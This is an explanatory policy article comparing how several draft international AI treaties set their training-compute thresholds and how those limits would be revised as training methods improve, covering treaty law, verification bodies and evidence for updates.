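# How draft international AI treaties provide for changing their compute thresholds

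## What a compute threshold is and which drafts are compared

A compute threshold is a limit on how much arithmetic a developer may perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers and campaigners published several draft treaties built around such limits. The strictest would ban all training above one figure and allow training above a lower figure only under supervision. They aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at every kind of intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it. All are proposals by private authors.

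The drafters point out that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation, so a limit that blocks dangerous training this year may allow it a few years later. A treaty of this kind therefore needs a way to change its limits, and the drafts differ on who may change them, on what evidence, by what vote and how fast.

### The texts

Three of the proposals are written as numbered articles that states could sign. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published the earliest, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (the 2023 compute-cap treaty, for short), in November 2023. Its main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems using more than an agreed amount of compute. The parties would also test emergency plans, negotiate over an agency to enforce the treaty, protect whistleblowers and promise to stay out of an AI arms race. In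 a forum post, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Wasil invited others to strengthen the text and describe the compute limits in more detail. A revised version of the treaty followed in September 2025.

The ISIA draft is named after the International Superintelligence Agency that it would create. Titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it appeared online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft pairs most articles with a commentary. Its drafters say they are not policymakers, claim no expertise in international law, and want readers to treat many of the numbers as guesses.

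The Coalition draft comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. It was published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles and puts a coalition led by the United States and China in charge of the limits. Most of its definitions match the ISIA draft word for word, and its drafters thank Soares, among others, for feedback. Because the two texts are closely related, their agreement on a number is weak evidence that the number is right.

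The Coalition draft has since appeared in two shorter forms. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, covers the articles one by one and repeats the thresholds unchanged. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on 15 July 2026. It has the same abstract as the full report but is sixteen pages long, compared with more than fifty.

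Other proposals describe a treaty without drafting one. The most complete is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025). It lists recommended provisions but gives no figure for its compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would have to submit to audits, and states would have to pause a project if the auditors found the risk unacceptable. AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that several governments set up to test advanced models, would choose the threshold.

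The same paper reviews earlier proposals, three of which give figures. Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) suggested an international organisation that would certify whether states enforce common standards, with licences for large training runs. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) would reserve large runs for a joint international laboratory. The third is from the campaign group PauseAI. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) defined their limits in words, as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. The signatories of the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* ask for worldwide compute thresholds and a procedure to lower them, but give no figure.

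### What the drafts count

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps until the model performs well on a huge body of examples, and each step takes many additions and multiplications. The total number of these operations is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The limit in all three treaty texts starts at 10^24 FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

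FLOP measures an amount of computing work, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two drafts from 2025 measure speed in units of the H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA that performs 990 trillion operations a second. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24 FLOP at a realistic rate. Neither draft allows a larger cluster outside monitored facilities. The cap on unmonitored speed thus helps enforce the cap on total work, because an illegal run on undeclared chips would take impractically long.

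The ISIA and Coalition drafts count operations in the same way. Computers can store a number in 8, 16 or 32 bits, and each operation takes fewer computing resources in a shorter format. Both drafts use either the total operations in the format the developer used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, restating 8-bit training in 16-bit operations would halve the count, so the original count would apply.

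The definition of a training run is also broad, covering any process that optimises a model's parameters, from the first large run on general data (pre-training) to later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (post-training). The definition of training methods excludes techniques that don't change the parameters, such as prompting, as well as the computation a finished model performs when somebody uses it (inference). Scholefield and colleagues note that some researchers would count only pre-training, while others would add post-training and even inference.

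Any further training of a model from before the treaty counts as post-training, and both drafts ban it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the general limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have publicly released the weights of many of these models. A treaty can stop people from making large modifications to those copies but not from using them.

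### Why drafters limit compute

The Coalition drafters would prefer to limit what a system can do. They settled for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP of a run in advance. Both 2025 drafts require a state to report a supervised run before it starts, with an estimate of its total FLOP. The timing matters to the drafters because a dangerous system is harder to govern once it exists. If merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, inspectors would have to police its use as well as its creation, and copies are easy to make.

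Compute can serve as a proxy for capability because models regularly improve as their developers put more compute into training, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Chips also suit inspection because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very few companies supply them. MIRI points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and that TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

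Arms control offers a precedent for treaties with numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it to show that a number prevents disputes over what looser wording means. The comparison fails when it comes to revising a limit, because kilotons measure the explosion itself, while FLOPs measure an input from which developers keep getting more capability.

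Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique Scholefield and colleagues discuss, objects that scaling laws are observed regularities and not laws of nature, which limits how well compute can stand in for risk. Critics of this kind want to use several measures together, but the other candidates also have problems. The number of parameters is correlated with training compute and is harder to monitor. There is no agreed way to measure the quality of training data, and using expected capability would again require prediction. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more modest use of compute thresholds, as an "initial filter" to identify models worth a closer look.

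That defence fits some of the drafts better than others. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a badly placed threshold leads to an unnecessary audit or a missed one. A prohibition threshold bans systems above it without further review, so an error in it either outlaws harmless systems or permits dangerous ones.

### The starting numbers

Each of the three treaty texts sets two main limits on training compute. Training above the higher limit, the prohibition threshold, is banned. The 2023 compute-cap treaty calls this the Moratorium Threshold, and the Coalition draft calls it the Strict Threshold. Training above the lower limit, the oversight threshold, is allowed only under supervision. The same two texts call this the Danger Threshold and the Monitored Threshold, respectively. The ISIA draft gives figures without naming the thresholds. The table's entries for TAISC, PauseAI and Trager's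 group follow the review by Scholefield and colleagues.

| Text | Oversight threshold (FLOP) | Prohibition threshold (FLOP) | Other figure or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | 10^21 | 10^24 | – |
| ISIA draft | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^23: ban on post-training |
| Coalition draft | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^23: ban on post-training |
| TAISC | – | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^23: above this, only the joint laboratory may train |
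| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | – | Number of parameters; capabilities expected to exceed those of GPT-4 |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | No figure | No figure | Pause if auditors find unacceptable risk |

The texts agree on 10^24 more than on any other threshold, though three of them set a ban there and Trager's requires a licence. Their lowest thresholds differ more. The 2023 treaty requires supervision from 10^21, which sixteen H100s would pass in under eighteen hours. MIRI likens a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university laboratory, so a great deal of ordinary academic work would need supervision under that treaty. The 2025 drafts start supervision at 10^22. Scher and colleagues reason that hobbyists would not cross that threshold by accident, and that models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless.

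Their case for 10^24 as the ban threshold is more tentative. Nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, so they chose a level at which they expect models to be safe with present methods, and rely on the gap between that level and the dangerous scale as a buffer. *If Anyone Builds It* calls such figures only best guesses that need more study.

Developers had already trained many models with more than 10^24 FLOP when the drafts appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. A ban at 10^24 would therefore have stopped any repeat of these runs, and that threshold is at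 most a tenth of the compute used in the largest ones. These counts stop in 2025.

Domestic laws have tended to set higher thresholds than the draft treaties and impose lighter requirements. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a California bill that the governor vetoed would have used the same threshold. The draft treaties would impose much harsher consequences at a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Some arms control treaties have also set limits below the level that states had already reached. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, obliged the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

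### How a fixed number loses force

Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. It may come from a better model design, a better training procedure or better data. Its effect on a treaty limit is simple to state. Let g be the yearly gain, so that after one year a developer needs only 1/g of the compute for the same result, after two years 1/g², and so on. If the treaty starts with a limit T0, the amount of compute that buys the same capability t years later is

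T(t) = T0 / g^t

This is the equivalent limit, the level to which the parties would have to cut the threshold to keep the same systems out of reach. A treaty that leaves its threshold at T0 in effect raises the limit by a factor of g every year.

The usual estimate of g, about 3, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), and Scher and colleagues adopt it as a description of the historical trend. The table applies it to a starting limit of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how long sixteen H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster under the 2025 drafts, would need for a run of that size.

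| Years after the start | Equivalent limit at g = 3 (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

The last column is more worrying for the drafters. At the start, a forbidden training run on undeclared chips takes so long that few would try it. Three years later, a cluster that no inspector visits can reach the same capability in a month. Scher and colleagues conclude that the size at which clusters are monitored would also have to fall by a factor of three each year, until inspectors were monitoring ordinary consumer computers. They consider this certainly wrong and perhaps impossible.

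The lower threshold also becomes outdated. In the 2025 drafts, the ban threshold is 100 times the reporting threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after about 4.2 years a run as capable as one at the original ban threshold would no longer have to be reported. In the 2023 compute-cap treaty, the ban threshold is 1,000 times the reporting threshold, so this would take about 6.3 years.

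The Coalition drafters set their limit below the compute of the leading 2025 models partly because they expect training methods to improve between publication and entry into force. The margin is small. If training efficiency triples each year, a 10^24 FLOP run in October 2026 would match a run of about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods of November 2025, which is nearly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

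These figures depend on g, and small errors in g compound each year. If the true gain were 2 a year, the equivalent limit after three years would be 1.3 × 10^23. If it were 5, the limit would be 8 × 10^21, already below the reporting threshold of both 2025 drafts. A body that wanted to keep the limit constant in real terms would need a good estimate of g, which changes over time and would have to be measured from whatever training the body could observe.

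The smooth curve is also misleading because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which is close to two years of average progress. If a jump of that size came after a treaty took effect, the compute needed to match a model trained at a 10^24 limit would immediately fall to 1.4 × 10^23. Scher and colleagues worry more about jumps than about the trend, because a steady threefold gain each year would give plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, while a breakthrough might give very little.

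Some gains would add little to the count. Since OpenAI's o-series of "reasoning" models, developers have improved results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, but the drafts' FLOP totals exclude that computation. A wholly different approach to AI might also need so much less compute than present methods that no plausible value of g would keep the threshold effective.

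Both 2025 drafts restrict research into better training methods, as well as providing for changes to their thresholds. To the extent that the restriction works, g falls towards 1 and the initial threshold stays meaningful for longer. The historical value of 3 then describes g without the treaty. The Coalition draft expects some progress despite the ban and would use the supervised runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to monitor it.

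## Where each draft writes the number, and what kind of act changes it

States can change a treaty in two ways. They can amend it, which normally requires each state to consent again. Or they can agree at the outset that some body may change certain details by a simpler procedure, and those changes bind them without a new signature. Which method applies to a compute threshold depends largely on where the drafters put the number and what powers they included for changing it.

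### Amendments and technical changes

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest working example of this distinction. Its articles contain the main obligations, and its annexes contain the details, including the lists of chemicals it covers. Article XV sets a separate procedure for each kind of change.

Amending the convention is hard. A conference on an amendment meets only if at least a third of the parties back the proposal within 30 days. The conference must adopt the text with a majority of all parties in favour and none against, and every state that voted yes must ratify it. The amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained, 30 days after the last of those ratifications.

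Changes to the annexes can follow a simpler procedure if they concern only "matters of an administrative or technical nature". The organisation's Director-General has 60 days to assess a proposal, and its Executive Council has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection. If the Council recommends adoption, the change passes unless a state objects within another 90 days, in which case the next conference of all the parties decides. By default, an approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval.

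This leaves room for argument over what counts as technical. The convention avoids that argument where it would matter most by using the lighter route for every change to the annex that lists the chemicals, however important the chemical. Some other passages in the annexes cannot be changed by that route, including the rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand on another's territory.

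States used the procedure in October 2018, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed a change to Schedule 1, one of the lists of chemicals. This led to the Conference of the States Parties' *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*. A proposal goes to the conference only when states have not accepted the Council's recommendation by staying silent, so at least one state had presumably objected.

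The procedure is slow compared with AI progress. A change can take 360 days to come into force: up to 90 for the Council to act, 90 for objections and a final wait of 180. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a limit equivalent to the original would be about a third as high by then. The Council can recommend a shorter final wait, but it cannot shorten the objection period.

### Where the figures stand

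None of the three treaty texts puts its thresholds in an annex.

| Draft | Where the 10^24 FLOP ban stands | Who may change it, on the face of the text | How the parties amend the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Article II(3), as a starting value | A future agency | No rule |
| ISIA draft | Article IV(1), as a bare figure | Technical Secretariat | Article XIV: every party must accept |
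| Coalition draft | Article II(8), as the definition of the Strict Threshold | Coalition Technical Body | Article XIV: the Executive Council must agree unanimously |

The two 2025 texts put numbers in their articles on purpose. Scher and colleagues included their best guesses to make the draft feel more concrete, and say that a real agreement plausibly would not contain them. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same explanation. Both draw a comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled its inspection details separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison does not suit a training limit very well, since the limit has to be the same for everyone. An annex common to all the parties would suit it better.

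The Coalition draft defines the Strict Threshold once, in Article II, and every later clause refers to it by name, so changing the figure there changes it throughout the agreement. The ISIA draft repeats its figures, so changing one can make it conflict with another. If the Technical Secretariat lowered the threshold for the ban in Article IV(1) to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, Article IV(2) would still require states to report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and would still treat 30 days without a reply as approval. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would then be illegal under Article IV(1) but could be approved by default under Article IV(2).

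The ISIA draft has a second gap of this kind. Article IV(1)(a) lets the Secretariat modify "these thresholds", which in context means the thresholds for the two bans in the same paragraph, on training and on post-training. The reporting threshold comes a paragraph later, and no clause there allows anyone to change it. This is probably an oversight, because the emergency power in Article III covers the compute thresholds of Article IV in general. The Coalition draft has the same narrow clause, but its Monitored Threshold is a definition, and the technical body has a separate power to change definitions.

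### A starting value without an amendment rule

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains the 2023 draft treaty and a summary of each article. Under Article II, the Moratorium Threshold "will start at" a stated figure. Article III describes the thresholds as imperfect proxies "that will be updated over time", but no article covers amendments.

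If a treaty has no such rule, the general law of treaties applies. Its main source is the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes as a codification of binding customary law. Customary law can also bind states that never joined the convention.

Article 39 of the convention allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement, under the ordinary rules for making treaties, including those on ratification. Article 40 requires that every party be notified of a proposed amendment and allowed to take part in negotiating it, but the amendment binds only the states that join it. The old text continues to apply between a state that has joined and one that has not.

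If the 2023 treaty had forty member states and thirty-nine agreed to cut the limit to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the fortieth could still host a run of 9 × 10^23, and a developer who wanted to keep training at the old scale could do so there. A state that joined later would take on the new limit towards the thirty-nine and the old one towards the fortieth, unless it declared otherwise. The treaty enters into force after only two ratifications, so a first amendment might need the agreement of no more than two governments, but each additional member could decline later amendments and keep the old limit.

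Under the fallback, some parties could still lower the limit among themselves. Article 41 lets a group of parties modify a treaty between themselves, after notifying the others, if the change does not harm other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. Those conditions would probably not let them raise the limit. States that want a lower limit may not need Article 41, because the 2023 treaty already allows any state to regulate systems below the thresholds, but neither route would bind a state that refuses.

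### Whether "initially" is enough

On a more generous reading, the 2023 text may let the parties change the figure without amending anything, because the thresholds are only "initially" set on the basis of compute and "start at" a figure.

The Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation lend this some support. Under Article 31, words have their ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. In ordinary English, something that starts at a value can move from it. The ban refers to the threshold by name, so a new figure would not change the ban's wording. A limit that nobody could lower would also defeat the purpose of a treaty whose drafters expected the limit to go out of date. Article 31 also takes into account any later agreement between the parties on how to apply a provision. If all the parties agreed on 3 × 10^23 at their yearly meeting in Geneva, they would have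 a good case that the new figure took effect immediately.

When the treaty begins, nobody has the power to change the number. At the yearly meeting, the parties "review" the Moratorium Threshold and "discuss possible changes". An international agency is responsible for "adjusting" the thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate about that agency. The drafters evidently knew how to write a power to change the number, but they did not give it to the meeting.

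The generous reading therefore saves the parties a round of ratification, but only if every party agrees. A party that objects can argue that a lower limit is a new obligation, not an interpretation of the old one. Article XII of the treaty sends such disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means, without requiring the parties to accept a court's jurisdiction. The thirty-nine states would then have to fall back on the Vienna rules.

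Creating the agency through a separate treaty would not necessarily solve this, because that treaty would bind only the states that joined it. A state that stayed out would argue that it never consented in advance to the agency's figures, and that Article VI merely describes what an agency "would" do.

The unit of measurement is harder to change than the number. Article I defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, and the updates promised in Article III cover only the thresholds. Developers also train in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and on a strict reading of Article I those operations do not count towards the limit. Counting them would take a full amendment, even on the generous reading of Article III.

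### Definitions inside an article

The amendment rule in both 2025 drafts conflicts with their own clauses on thresholds. Article XIV in each defines amendments as revisions to "the main body and Articles". The threshold figures are in articles, so on a literal reading any change to them is an amendment. But the same paragraph lets the technical body change "specific definitions and implementation methods", including in Article IV, subject to the Executive Council.

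In both drafts, the stronger reading is that the technical body can change the thresholds without an amendment. Article IV(1)(a) expressly lets it modify them, and that clause would be redundant if every new figure needed an amendment. Article XIV also reserves amendments for "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles or the way the institutions decide. Lowering a limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 to keep pace with better methods serves the purpose of the ban rather than revising it.

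The commentary on the Coalition draft is less consistent. In one note on Article XIV, Scher and colleagues write that details can change much more easily and rapidly than the agreement itself. In another, they call the agreement resilient to pressure to relax its thresholds because such changes need consensus in the Executive Council, which is the rule for amendments. The two notes are partly compatible, since each Council member can also veto a technical change, but they still differ when a member neither agrees nor objects. Neither draft defines how large a change to a number must be to count as a fundamental revision. For example, raising the limit to 10^27 FLOP would leave the wording of the ban intact but permit almost everything the ban was meant to stop.

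Whether a change counts as technical or as an amendment matters much more in the ISIA draft than in the Coalition draft. In the ISIA draft, a technical change needs a majority of a fifteen-member council, while an amendment needs acceptance by every party. However, an amendment that the Council recommends is treated as approved if no state rejects it within 90 days. This clause closely resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for technical changes, but it lacks that treaty's provision for a conference to decide when a party objects, so a single rejection blocks the amendment. In the Coalition draft, an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees, and the Council at first has two members. Other parties receive the proposed text with an explanation and may recommend amendments of their own. They would be bound without consenting again, which the Vienna Convention permits because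 its default rules apply only where a treaty does not provide otherwise.

### What an annex would add

The 2023 compute-cap treaty would benefit most from moving its figure to an annex, but the move would achieve nothing by itself. An annex is part of the treaty, so without its own amendment procedure it would fall under the same Vienna rules. The parties would also need a clause giving their yearly conference the power to revise the annex. A state would then accept future figures when it joined, and could no longer keep the old limit by declining to sign a new agreement.

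Moving the compute thresholds to an annex could make them slower to change under the ISIA draft. As the draft stands, the Secretariat and a majority of the Council could change the training limit. Annexes are adopted and revised by the Conference of the Parties, where every member has a vote, on the Council's recommendation, and the Conference need meet only once a year. The draft already leaves matters such as the allocation of Council seats and a fuller list of chip-making equipment to annexes. Moving the thresholds there would give every member a say in the treaty's most important number and put the figures in one place. To preserve the present speed, the drafters would have to write the Secretariat's power to change the thresholds into the annex.

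Scher and colleagues suggest adding language to the Coalition draft like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with less stringent approval for technical changes. This would mainly make the draft clearer. Copying the whole procedure would suit their design badly, because it gives every party a right to object and takes most of a year. The draft would do better to copy only the sentence that puts all changes to the chemicals annex under the less stringent process. A similar sentence for a thresholds annex would remove the conflict within Article XIV. The draft would also need to name a body to revise annexes, since it leaves several details to them and gives nobody that power.

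## Who studies the evidence and proposes a change

In both 2025 drafts, the technical body proposes technical changes to a threshold through its Director-General. A member state that wants a lower limit can ask for an amendment, but no clause lets it use the quicker technical route. How well the limit keeps up with training methods therefore depends on what the body's staff can find out. The 2023 compute-cap treaty does not have such staff yet.

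### The agency that the 2023 treaty leaves to negotiation

Article VI of the 2023 treaty obliges the parties only to negotiate over an agency. It sets no deadline and does not cover the agency's members, head, staff or budget. Under the article, the agency's main job would be to make sure that states keep to the treaty. The agency would also research "highly powerful artificial intelligence systems" to learn how to control them, and it would adjust both thresholds.

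Until the agency exists, the parties have to judge the thresholds themselves at their yearly meeting, using whatever information they have. Developers working between the two thresholds must show their own governments that they follow suitable safeguards, which may include predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. States promise to share information about AI capabilities and to report any insights about dangerous ones, and civilian developers must do the same. These duties could produce useful evidence, but no article names anyone to collect it, make it comparable or estimate how fast training methods are improving. If one government reported that a run of 10^23 FLOP now matched last year's runs of 3 × 10^23, the others would have no common test to check the claim.

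There is a good argument for letting one agency do the research and set the thresholds. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, nobody else would be building larger systems, so an agency with its own research programme might be the only body able to learn from experience which of them are dangerous. The research might also help it hire good people. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and others arguing that international research projects may help attract technical talent to the institutions that oversee an agreement.

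The main objection is that an agency that builds powerful systems would have a conflict of interest, because it would judge the safety of its own work and benefit from rules that let it continue. Researchers already raise the same concern about companies that evaluate their own models. The conflict is especially serious in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, because Article VI does not require a council of states to approve the agency's changes to the threshold. The draft also allows the ban to end if the agency finds compelling evidence that it can build superintelligence safely.

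The research role also conflicts with the ban. Article II requires states to prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above the Moratorium Threshold, and it contains no exemption for the agency. Negotiators could keep most of the benefit by having a research branch publish what it learned and a separate branch, with no systems of its own to defend, propose the thresholds.

### The technical bodies in the 2025 drafts

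The 2025 drafts come closer to this separation, since neither technical body would build advanced AI. Their own research would be on ways to monitor chips. The ISIA draft also lets states make voluntary contributions to AI safety research, including alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (understanding how they work internally).

Both bodies start with the same seven divisions, four of which matter for the thresholds. Technical Reviews seems the best fit for model testing, and Chip Use Verification Safeguards would check what data centres are doing. Research Controls would police the limits on research, and Information Consolidation would receive intelligence from states and reports from whistleblowers. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her. Neither draft sets qualifications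 for the staff or creates an outside scientific panel to check their findings.

The drafts differ more in what the body receives and who else can see it.

| | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Report before a supervised run | Training code and estimated FLOP, with supervised access to the data | The same, with the training data included in the report |
| Permission to start | 30 days without a reply counts as approval, but the agency can extend the period | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
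| Training methods allowed | No approved list | Only methods on a list kept by the technical body |
| Who receives information about runs | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation | The United States and China receive everything |
| Who pays for the body | All parties, on a scale based on United Nations contributions | Members of the Executive Council |

Under the Coalition draft, the United States and China would at first fund the body, appoint its Director-General and be able to dismiss them. A Director-General who wanted a limit that both governments disliked would have little protection. But the two governments would be well placed to check a proposal, because the body must share all its information and each country also runs its own verification effort.

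The ISIA draft spreads the cost more widely but protects developers' secrets more strictly. Both drafts let the technical body give governments a summary of its test results, and the Director-General may release details if that seems necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A government on the ISIA council might therefore have to judge a proposed limit from a summary alone. This secrecy makes a disputed proposal harder to defend, though developers have good reason to want it.

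### From a reported run to a proposed limit

To justify a new threshold, the technical body needs to know how much compute went into each model and how capable it turned out to be. The Coalition draft provides for both.

For compute, the body starts from the estimate in the state's report on a planned run. On-site inspectors check the code against the body's list of approved methods, the AI Technique Whitelist. During the run, the body can compare the estimate with what the chips do. Article VII allows several methods for this, including measuring a data centre's power use and repeating a declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result.

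To assess what a model can do, the body can ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. Checkpoints would let staff watch abilities develop, and the body can pause a run if those abilities look worrying. Article XIII also lets it require tests, which its own officials carry out at its facilities or at monitored clusters. The results "will inform whether the thresholds" on training, and the limits on chip clusters, chip use and research, need revision. Scher and colleagues also want reviewers to examine training data for signs that a developer is preparing a model for a dangerous task, such as automating AI research.

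With enough results of this kind, staff could estimate g, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed each year. Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP reaches some score in the treaty's first year, and two years later a model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP reaches the same score. The compute needed has fallen by a factor of four in two years, so g is 2. To keep the original level of capability out of reach, the limit would also have to fall by a factor of four, from 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

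Neither draft requires this calculation or any other. Under Article XIII, the body "may" require tests, but the article sets no schedule and names no result that would oblige the Director-General to act. Even if staff found that the equivalent limit had fallen by a factor of four, the Director-General could still propose nothing. The 2023 treaty, by contrast, provides for a yearly review but assigns nobody to prepare the evidence for it. Requiring a yearly report on the value of g would be a small change to the 2025 drafts, and would make it visible when the Director-General did not act.

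Article XIII of *If Anyone Builds It* is almost identical, with the new agency in place of the Coalition's technical body. The ISIA draft also lets the agency demand checkpoints and pause runs. Its rule for when the agency doesn't respond within 30 days weakens supervision more than the evidence, because the agency could still ask for the model later and test it.

### What the evidence would miss

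All of this evidence comes from declared runs. A state or company that trained a model in secret would not submit it for testing, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need not be reported. If a developer found a way to train a very capable model with 5 × 10^21 FLOP, sixteen H100s could do it in under four days, legally and without anyone telling the technical body. Article XIII would not apply because the run was never declared, even though such a result should prompt a lower limit.

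The testing power also excludes most models made before the treaty. It covers models made through declared training or post-training, so an older model is covered only if somebody trains it further and declares the run. Staff could still download and test older models whose weights are public, but Article XIII gives the body no power to demand tests of those that companies keep private.

That gap matters because old models can improve without further training. A new way of writing prompts, the instructions given to a model, could make an existing model perform much better on an important test. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for the technical body to follow such methods. The 2023 treaty also lists new prompting techniques among the reasons dangerous AI will need less compute over time. The ISIA draft's research ban leaves prompting out. The Coalition draft's list of restricted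 research doesn't mention it either, although the commentary would include algorithms used when a model runs.

Gains from better prompting can also go undetected in the comparison used to estimate g. If better prompts help the older and the newer model equally, one still needs four times the compute of the other, so the estimate of g is still 2. But both models are now more capable than they seemed when the treaty began. If the new prompts improve models as much as doubling the training compute would, the limit in the example would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^23. Staff would notice this only if they retested old models with the new prompts.

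Even a single test result can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that evaluation is an immature science in which changing the prompt can greatly alter a model's score. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Some developers claim to get better performance from their own models than outsiders do, because they know them best. Under both drafts, officials run the tests, which avoids the developer's conflict of interest but may lose some of that expertise. Neither draft expressly requires the developer to help.

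Luca Righetti, in a 2024 article that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice make a weapon. He favours tests that could persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

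A trial like that would help in deciding where the danger begins. Lowering the threshold to match algorithmic progress requires less evidence, because the body only has to show that the same performance now takes less compute. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models, could support that claim even if nobody agreed on how dangerous the performance was. The drafts' evidence is therefore better suited to adjusting a limit than to choosing the first one.

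The research bans complicate even this more modest task. If the tests show little improvement, the bans may be working, or progress may have continued in secret. The Coalition draft's whitelist makes it harder to tell which, because supervised runs can use only approved methods and so reveal little about new ones. A developer who submitted code with an unlisted method would show inspectors that somebody had made progress, but might also give them proof of illegal research.

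Monitoring AI research could also provide evidence for changing the thresholds. Both drafts divide restricted research into a banned category and a controlled one, and states must make the controlled work available for the technical body to review. The body can also arrange interviews with former AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with probably only hundreds of people critical to frontier development, so monitoring a large share of them may be feasible. But they say that a few researchers working on a different approach to AI, with ordinary hardware, would be harder to notice. Reports from these checks go to the Executive Council, but Article XIII lists only model tests as evidence for changing thresholds. The drafters could add the findings from research monitoring to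 that list.

### National institutes and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, would rely on existing AI Safety Institutes instead of creating a technical body. The institutes would set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. They could also supplement compute with other measures. The British and American institutes already have some relevant experience, having jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

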